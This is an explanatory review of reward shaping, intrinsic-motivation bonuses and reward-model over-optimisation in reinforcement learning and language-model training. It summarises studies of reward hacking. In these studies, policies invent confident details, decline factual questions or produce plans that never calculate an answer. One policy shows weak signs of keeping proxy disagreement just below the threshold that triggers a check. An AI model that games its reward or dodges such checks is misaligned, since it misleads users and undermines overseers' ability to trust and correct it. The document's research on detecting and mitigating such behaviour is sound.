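*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several newer exploration bonuses while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the wider set of seven hard exploration games. On easier games they sometimes lowered scores, in some cases below those of an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

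*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 61 games. The estimated probability that an agent with an RND bonus outscores one trained on the true reward alone was 0.49 (interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus made no difference on average across the games, but agents with it did much better on Montezuma's Revenge and much worse on James Bond.

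The two studies report conflicting results on Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because they used different learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works with one algorithm can fail with another.

Chen and colleagues also tried several values of the weight λ on a subset of games, and none improved RND consistently. Making the intrinsic and task rewards about equal in size improved performance a lot on James Bond but reduced it on Yars' Revenge. The difficulty of exploring a game did not reliably predict which weight would work best. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a high weight did better there than a low one.

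### Constraining the internal reward

Chen and colleagues concluded that the weight should change during training. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much true reward as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

Nobody knows the right-hand side of the constraint in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the true reward alone and uses its performance as an estimate. The two policies take turns:

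1. The mixed policy trains on (1 + α)r_E + r_I, where α is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts.
2. When the objective stops improving, the algorithm compares how much true reward the two policies earn. If the mixed policy earns less, α rises and the true reward counts for more. If it earns more, α falls.
3. The task-only policy then trains until it stops gaining on the mixed policy, and the cycle repeats.

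With a constant bonus of 0.05, the robot earns 5 by waiting and 1 + α by finishing, so finishing is better once α exceeds 4. If neither policy has found any true reward yet, the constraint gives the agent no reason to stop exploring.

To save data, each policy learns from episodes the other collected. This works only while the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much an update can gain by making them differ.

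Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a rewarding spot at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new random positions every episode. The dots kept producing RND errors, much as the television did in the maze. The RND agent did worse than one trained on the true reward alone, and EIPO did slightly better than both. The multiplier α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off once the agent found the true reward, and then rose.

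On the 61 Atari games, the probability that EIPO outscored training on the true reward alone was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for plain RND. The probability that EIPO outscored a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule was 0.59. A fixed schedule suits games where exploration matters less as training goes on, which was true of most games but not all. One exception was Carnival, where α fell late in training and the score jumped.

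On the games where RND already helped, EIPO scored 436 on average and RND with normalised true rewards scored 427. Both intervals ran from about 100 to over 850, so the results don't show that either method is better. EIPO's advantage was also less consistent when another type of curiosity reward was used, which may mean that EIPO's settings need tuning.

The constraint is weak when the task-only policy is stuck, because a mixed policy that is equally stuck satisfies it.

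### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues took a different approach and changed the bonus so that it cannot affect which policy is best. Ordinary potential-based shaping needs a potential for each state, but a novelty bonus depends on the agent's history. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus F as usual and takes back the whole amount on the last step of the episode. If the last step is number N − 1, the bonus for that step becomes

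$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the extra discounting of the deduction, which comes later than the bonuses it cancels. With λ = 0.05, the robot waits three steps and collects bonuses of 0.025, 0.017 and 0.0125. Going through the door then brings a deduction of 0.055, which lowers its total return from 1.024 to 0.970. Finishing at once gives a return of 1, so it is the best policy again.

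The guarantee holds only if the bonus does not depend on the agent's future actions. This excludes rewards for *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence its future states.

A bonus can still help even if it is later deducted in full within the same episode, because the agent takes time to learn about the deduction. Until then, the bonus encourages it to explore. If the agent learns about the deduction before it has solved the task, the benefit disappears early.

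The deduction also has an unwanted side effect. Because novelty bonuses are positive, the agent first learns that the start of an episode is good and that the end, where the goal lies, is bad. Long episodes make this worse. At γ = 0.99, the deduction for the first bonus in a 640-step episode is about 615 times the bonus itself. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that bonuses and deductions both average about zero.

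They compared these versions on DoorKey, the MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door. The table shows how many training steps each agent needed to solve the task reliably, and then the average length of its later episodes.

| Added reward | λ = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | λ = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | λ = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Never | Never |
| Novelty bonus | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
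| Bonus paid back | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Never | Never |
| Bonus paid back, average subtracted | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

In the two right-hand columns, the agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but took about ten more steps than the agent with the corrected bonus. We would expect this delay from the robot example, and a success rate would not reveal it. The simple version of PBIM failed completely in both columns, even though it has the same theoretical guarantee as the adjusted version (cause 2).

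Forbes and colleagues report highly significant differences, but they appear to have trained only one agent per condition, with 16 copies of the environment running in parallel. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about how another training run would turn out.

In a second task, run ten times per condition, the agent walks along a cliff to a goal and receives a deliberately unhelpful bonus. Agents with the plain bonus did not reach the goal, while those with the adjusted PBIM bonus did as well as agents without a bonus. On a much longer cliff, agents with adjusted PBIM earned significantly more than those without a bonus, but agents did not learn to reach the goal consistently with any method.

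### A second agent that sets the reward

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, replaced the fixed formula for novelty with a second learner. In their method, ReLara, a *policy agent* acts in the environment. At each step, a *reward agent* receives the state and the chosen action and outputs a suggested reward, r_S. The policy agent trains on r_E + βr_S, where r_E is the true reward and β is a weight. The reward agent trains on r_E alone, so it learns to output rewards that lead the policy agent to more true reward.

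The reward agent's suggestions are random at first. Ma and colleagues argue that this helps exploration, because it pushes the policy agent in many directions while the true reward is still zero. In a task where a car must reach a flag on a hill, the suggestions were uniformly random for the first 50,000 steps. By step 100,000, the reward agent was giving higher rewards near the flag.

The ReLara experiments used ten control tasks that gave a reward of 1 only when the agent met the target. The table shows returns averaged over training for some of these tasks.

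| Task | ReLara | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot crawls a set distance | 67.8 | 9.6 |
| Robot arm pushes a cube to a target | 58.7 | 0.6 |
| Humanoid robot stays upright | 160.3 | 159.8 |
| Robot arm touches a target | 103.6 | 110.4 |
| Car reaches the flag | 0.89 | 0.94 |

ReLara's lead was largest where the other methods almost never succeeded. ReLara usually did best with the weight β at 0.2 or 0.3, and larger weights made its results more variable. Ma and colleagues expect ReLara to be unnecessary or even harmful when the true reward is already dense.

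Ma and colleagues also write that ReLara keeps the best policy consistent with the original task, because the reward agent has no goal of its own. This is not guaranteed, since the policy agent still maximises the sum of the two rewards and the suggestions need not have a potential-based form. With β = 0.2, for example, a constant suggestion of 1 would make waiting at the door worth 20. The reward agent would have to learn to stop making that suggestion, and Ma and colleagues have no proof that the two agents converge.

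A shaping reward learned from the true reward can also reinforce an early mistake. Devidze and colleagues built tasks in which the agent could earn 1 at the goal or 0.01 in an easier way. In one task, the agent needed the correct one of ten keys to earn 1 at the goal, but could earn 0.01 there without it. Three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse on this task than no shaping, because they reinforced the small true reward that the agent had found first. A method that combined a learned reward with a fading bonus did best.

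### A learned reward that outlives its source

EIPO and ReLara both use the true reward to correct the internal one during training. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies what happens when that correction stops. It uses a small reinforcement learning task to model how children keep pursuing their caregivers' values when no caregiver is present.

An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and turning has no penalty. For the first 6,000 episodes, a caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The caregiver then leaves, and an ordinary agent soon stops going to the square because moving now only reduces its reward.

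A second agent also trains a network to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and action. It uses the predictions only once the caregiver has gone, in place of the real reward. Over ten runs, this agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The predicted reward also supported new learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five after the caregiver had left. Agents that kept learning from the predicted reward outperformed agents whose policy was frozen. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of agents that still received the caregiver's reward.

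Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied incomplete internalisation by training the network on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the predicted reward rose, but the agent reached fewer goals. It had learned to walk in loops that the network wrongly scored as rewarding. This is over-optimisation (cause 4), because the agent started with a good policy and lost it by training on the proxy.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that an error of about 13% of the caregiver's reward would be enough to make spinning more rewarding than reaching squares. Suppose the agent needs five actions to reach a square, three of them forward. It then earns 0.4 − 0.135 = 0.265 per square, or about 0.053 per action. If the network wrongly predicts more than 0.053 per turn for turning on the spot, spinning yields more reward.

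Such an error cannot be detected from the agent's behaviour while the caregiver is present, because the network's predictions do not yet affect that behaviour. It shows only after the caregiver has gone, when nothing is left to correct it. Each doubling of the number of caregiver rewards given before the caregiver left cut the network's prediction error about tenfold. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested the resulting behaviour at only two amounts of data, so the experiment does not show how much data is enough.

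Accurate predictions would not help if the caregiver rewarded the wrong thing. In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached its goal. The agent learned to move the boulder and kept doing so after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a person might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. The agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, which is the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues analysed.

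## Experiments with reward models trained on preferences

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, the caregiver knew exactly when the agent had reached the green square, but nobody has such a simple rule for judging whether an answer to a question is helpful. Developers of language models therefore ask people to compare answers and train a reward model on their choices. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, which takes the place of the true reward. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

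### From choices to scores

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the usual way to fit these scores. It assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

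$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of 1 gives a probability P of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 lower.

Training a reward model to predict people's choices between answers rewards any feature that helps predict those choices, whether or not people care about it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Extremal Goodhart can also occur, because a policy in training may soon produce answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

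### A large model in place of people

Tracking the true reward during training would require people to rate answers from every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is the *gold reward*. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

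The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy doesn't change, but the distribution of selected answers has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the policy's ordinary distribution. The second method was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

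With n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model gave this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the experiment counts it as the best answer. The design can measure only errors between the labels and the proxy. It misses errors between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of human labellers choosing a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball. The gold model also applies one fixed standard, whereas people disagree. And because the gold model and the proxies are all language models, they may make the same mistakes, and the gold reward would then keep rising while the policy exploited them.

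### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. In both cases it rose and then fell. They found formulas that fit the two curves by trial and error:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. The peak is at

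$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and its height is b times d*. After the peak, the gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

The table uses made-up constants, with b = 0.25 for both methods, a = 1 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Gold reward is in standard deviations above the original policy.

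| KL divergence | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 36 | impractical | – | 0.91 |
| 100 | impractical | – | 0.24 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 16.4. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

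Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe over-optimisation (cause 4), which was less severe with larger proxies. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

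In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty made the policy stop diverging from the initial policy sooner, which had the same effect on the gold reward as ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Methods without a separate reward model

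As in the earlier table of three answers, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting policy. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model produces a loss that trains the policy directly on people's choices. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind.

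Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO and two similar methods also over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 replaced the gold model as the judge, comparing each summary with one from the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined with one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

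These methods have no fixed reward model for the policy to exploit, so something else must cause the decline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which start out equally likely. One person prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two answers, so it is the same for a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as for one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though nobody has judged the third answer.

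A developer can't easily spot the decline from the training data either. With DPO, a model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had little or no correlation with its win rate.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but they found no clear formula for the relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides a formula that includes both the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K.

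Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to at most 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used a proxy to select among them, trying both best-of-n and the exponential reweighting from the earlier table of three answers. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any selection strength.

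This peak grew in proportion to the square root of log M, plus a constant. When the labels matched the gold model's preferences exactly, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. With random noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%. However, log M without the square root did almost as well. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root of log M and only 80% for the square root of M. Returns clearly diminish quickly as M grows, but the exact formula is less certain.

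The formula comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so on average they provide information about at most 2pM answers relevant to the prompt.

Let Z be the amount by which the best of these relevant answers beats the average, or zero if none does. No policy can gain more than the expected value of Z, because it knows nothing about the other answers. For any positive number t,

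$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the maximum over the answers with a sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it comes to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A similar argument for the KL budget gives the same expression with K in place of the logarithm, so its limit is σ√(2K). Both limits apply, and the gain in units of σ is therefore at most

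$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The table shows this ceiling for p = 0.01. The middle column gives the KL budget beyond which only more data can raise it.

| Comparisons, M | Largest useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling from about 4.2 to 4.7, or 12%. To benefit, the developer must also raise the KL budget from 8.7 to 11.0. These figures assume a value of p that Aouad and colleagues didn't measure. With p = 0.001, the same increase in data raises the ceiling from 3.6 to 4.2.

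The experiments don't show whether the limit for the largest dataset came from the budget or the data. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8.0, which is below the 8.7 in the table. The assumption that rewards are normally distributed also holds only approximately, and the gold scores for all four prompts examined had a longer tail on the low side.

The ceiling explains why the gold reward reaches a plateau, but not why it declines. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons contain no further information about which answers are better (cause 3). In the proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling, the proxy's score for an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected gold reward, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the latter. A decline requires a proxy that is systematically wrong, such as one that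 overrates unusual answers. The experiments can't fill this gap, because the fitted formula uses only each proxy's peak, not what happened after it.

### A plateau in a full training run

Aouad and colleagues selected answers from a fixed model and trained no policy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did use reinforcement learning. They trained small policies from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, against proxies from each family, and averaged two larger reward models to get the gold reward. They measured how much of the proxy's rise was not matched by the gold reward:

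$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

The unmatched share is the fraction of the proxy reward's gain that the gold reward's gain doesn't match, with both gains measured in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unmatched share is 40%. By the end of training, it was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and proxy. The gold reward mostly levelled off, and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Proxies trained on more data were harder to exploit. With best-of-64 selection, the average unmatched share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000, and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

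The gold reward stayed steady even though the policies' behaviour changed greatly. Neither proxy could check facts, but they made different mistakes. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers to questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The rates before this training were already 83% for the Qwen policy and 95% for the Llama policy. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. The Llama policy trained on it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

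Wang and colleagues had to ask these questions separately, because few of the prompts used to calculate the gold reward had false premises or lacked an answer. An average gold reward can therefore also mislead because of the prompts chosen. The choice of gold model matters too. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of test pairs, while two judge models from another family agreed with the gold reward on only 85% and 86%.

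### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL budget is the simplest remedy, and a developer who knows where the gold reward peaks can stop optimizing there. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests increasing the budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the developer can't calculate a specific budget without estimating p.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their runs to the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But they ran each of these settings only once. The drops in their main runs, which used a penalty of 0.005, ranged from 0.00 to 0.10, so some runs with a stronger penalty did no better than the run with the weakest one.

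Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. Their method maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Here R̃ is the proxy, σ is its standard deviation under the base policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward under that policy. Each μ is an *occupancy measure*, the set of discounted counts that Karwowski and colleagues used as coordinates, rescaled to add up to 1. The χ² divergence squares each new share, divides the square by the old share, adds up the results and subtracts 1.

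The χ² penalty is much larger than the KL penalty for behaviour that was originally very rare. Suppose the starting policy produces an exploit with probability one in a million, and training makes it certain. The KL divergence is then only 13.8, while the square root of the χ² divergence is about 1,000. Comparing occupancy measures also accounts for where actions lead. A small change in how a car steers hardly alters its action probabilities, but can put the car off the road most of the time.

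In the earlier example with three answers, the proxy overrated the third, which was the worst, and the correlation of r = 0.88 gives λ = 0.034. In a new calculation, the best policy under this penalty chooses the first answer about 95% of the time and the third about 5%, for an average acceptability of 0.87. The best result with a KL penalty was 0.86, which required choosing the right strength. The new formula gives the strength directly, provided the designer knows r.

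Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on RLHF and on three problems from Pan and colleagues: traffic, lockdowns and insulin. They report that in all four, penalising changes in occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising changes in action probabilities. The results also depended less on the penalty's strength with χ² than with KL. The steep χ² penalty also discourages excellent answers that the base policy rarely gives, so the method depends on a good base policy.

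### Scoring cautiously

Another approach is *pessimistic* scoring, which penalises answers when the proxy's reward estimate is less trustworthy because it is based on little evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods of this kind. If one answer scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.3 and another scores 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, subtracting the uncertainty puts the second answer ahead, 0.65 to 0.50.

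Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take pessimism further. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting objective is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, but for a proxy with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the penalty is √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²). The two weights are similar at r = 0.9 (0.48 and 0.44) but differ by a factor of two at r = 0.5 (1.73 and 0.87).

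In five environments, Liu and colleagues' method beat Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimises that quantity. More usefully, Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards over a wide range of correlations. But the designer still has to choose r without seeing the true reward.

Pessimism can also be too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues against protecting only the absolute level of reward and instead optimises *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Suppose the true reward is one of two possibilities. A cautious policy earns 0.50 under either, and a bolder one earns 0.45 under the first and 0.95 under the second. Pessimism picks the cautious policy because its worst case is better by 0.05. But that policy could fall short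 of the best by 0.45, and the bolder one by only 0.05, so minimising worst-case regret favours the bolder policy.

A developer can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and looking at where they disagree. Such an *ensemble* might use the lowest score any member gives, which works if the members make different mistakes. If one gives a bad answer 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, taking the minimum removes the exploit, but if both give it 0.9, the minimum is still 0.9.

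Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. The second study's title includes the caveat that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking", and Wang and colleagues cite it for the finding that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Their own ensemble had one proxy from each of two model families, which should have made its errors less alike. But the resulting policy did worse than one trained on a single proxy, and its answers grew to 728 tokens on average. This result comes from only two runs with a two-member ensemble, so larger ensembles might still help.

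### Fresh judgements during training

The remedies above are meant to make better use of a fixed set of comparisons. A developer can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. The ceiling from Aouad and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the pairs were chosen before anyone knew which answers were good.

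Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the constants a and b stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With the constants from the earlier table and d = 4, the formula gives a gold reward of 1.01 after one round, 1.71 after two and 2.40 after four. The predicted reward grows without limit as k increases, so the formula must fail at some point, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. According to Wang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues (2025) later found that repeated rounds reduce over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

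Wang and colleagues tested a more direct method, in which the gold model checks a random sample of answers during training. A checked answer receives its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set amount. They lowered the penalty as checks became more frequent, so that the probability of a check times the penalty was always 1. Because the gold reward was now part of training, it was no longer an independent measure, so they used the two judge models to compare the final answers with those from before reinforcement learning.

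| Training method | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| One proxy, no checks | 66.6% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |
| Random checks on 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 5% of answers, no fines | 68.0% |
| Random checks on 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where the two proxies disagree, with fines | 73.1% |

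Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few huge penalties dominated the updates. Checking the answers on which the proxies disagreed gave the highest win rate, but was about as efficient per check as random checking. The share of answers checked this way rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. There were weak signs that the policy had learned to keep the disagreement on some answers just below the level that triggered a check.

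Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them requires about 61,000 gold scores. This takes little effort when the gold model is a program, but it would be a large job for human raters, who would also have to score answers on a consistent scale instead of choosing between two.

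## Language-model training with a reward for every step

Gold scores are easy to compute when a task has a definite answer. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This *outcome reward* is close to the true reward, but it carries little information about a long solution. A solution with one slip in the last of thirty steps gets the same 0 as one that is wrong throughout.

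A *process reward* scores each step instead. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a network trained to predict whether a step is correct. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on a public collection of about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. The reward model was good at choosing between finished solutions. A language model solved 42.4% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt, and 62.6% when the reward model picked the best of 1,024 attempts. Picking the most common answer gave 57.4%.

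With process rewards, a model also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy that outcome rewards produced. But the process reward model is a proxy, and training has to combine its many scores into one quantity to maximise. How the scores are combined affects what the model being trained can exploit.

### What a step is worth when scores add up

Standard reinforcement learning adds the scores. The credit for step t is the expected sum of its own score and all later ones, with discounting:

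$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

Training makes steps with high credit more likely and steps with low credit less likely. If step scores are summed without discounting, ten steps that each score 0.9 total 9, while the same argument in two such steps totals 1.8. Padding a solution can therefore raise its reward, much as repeating a cycle with positive reward does. The kind of step also matters, because some kinds are easier to score well on.

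Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with one sampled solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The solution has three planning steps followed by six that carry out the plan. The scores in the table are the differences between the summed credits in their example, and the last column applies their alternative formula, explained below.

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
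|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summed credit is positive for every planning step and negative for every solving step, even the two solving steps that scored well. An update on this solution makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve. Stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt.

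The model learned to do this. When asked to evaluate a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps describing which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results to get the final value, but the model never calculated any numbers.

Training with summed credit collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. A run that added outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems also collapsed at step 25.

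### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If w is the lowest-scoring step, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the example, every step up to the seventh gets −0.70, so training no longer favors planning over solving. The credit also stays within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

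The actual training used a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sums as usual. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the first five steps in the table would get about −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

They trained three models on about 8,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best saved copy of each model.

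| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Outcome rewards on all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Process rewards only, minimum credit | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Process rewards, plus outcome rewards on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

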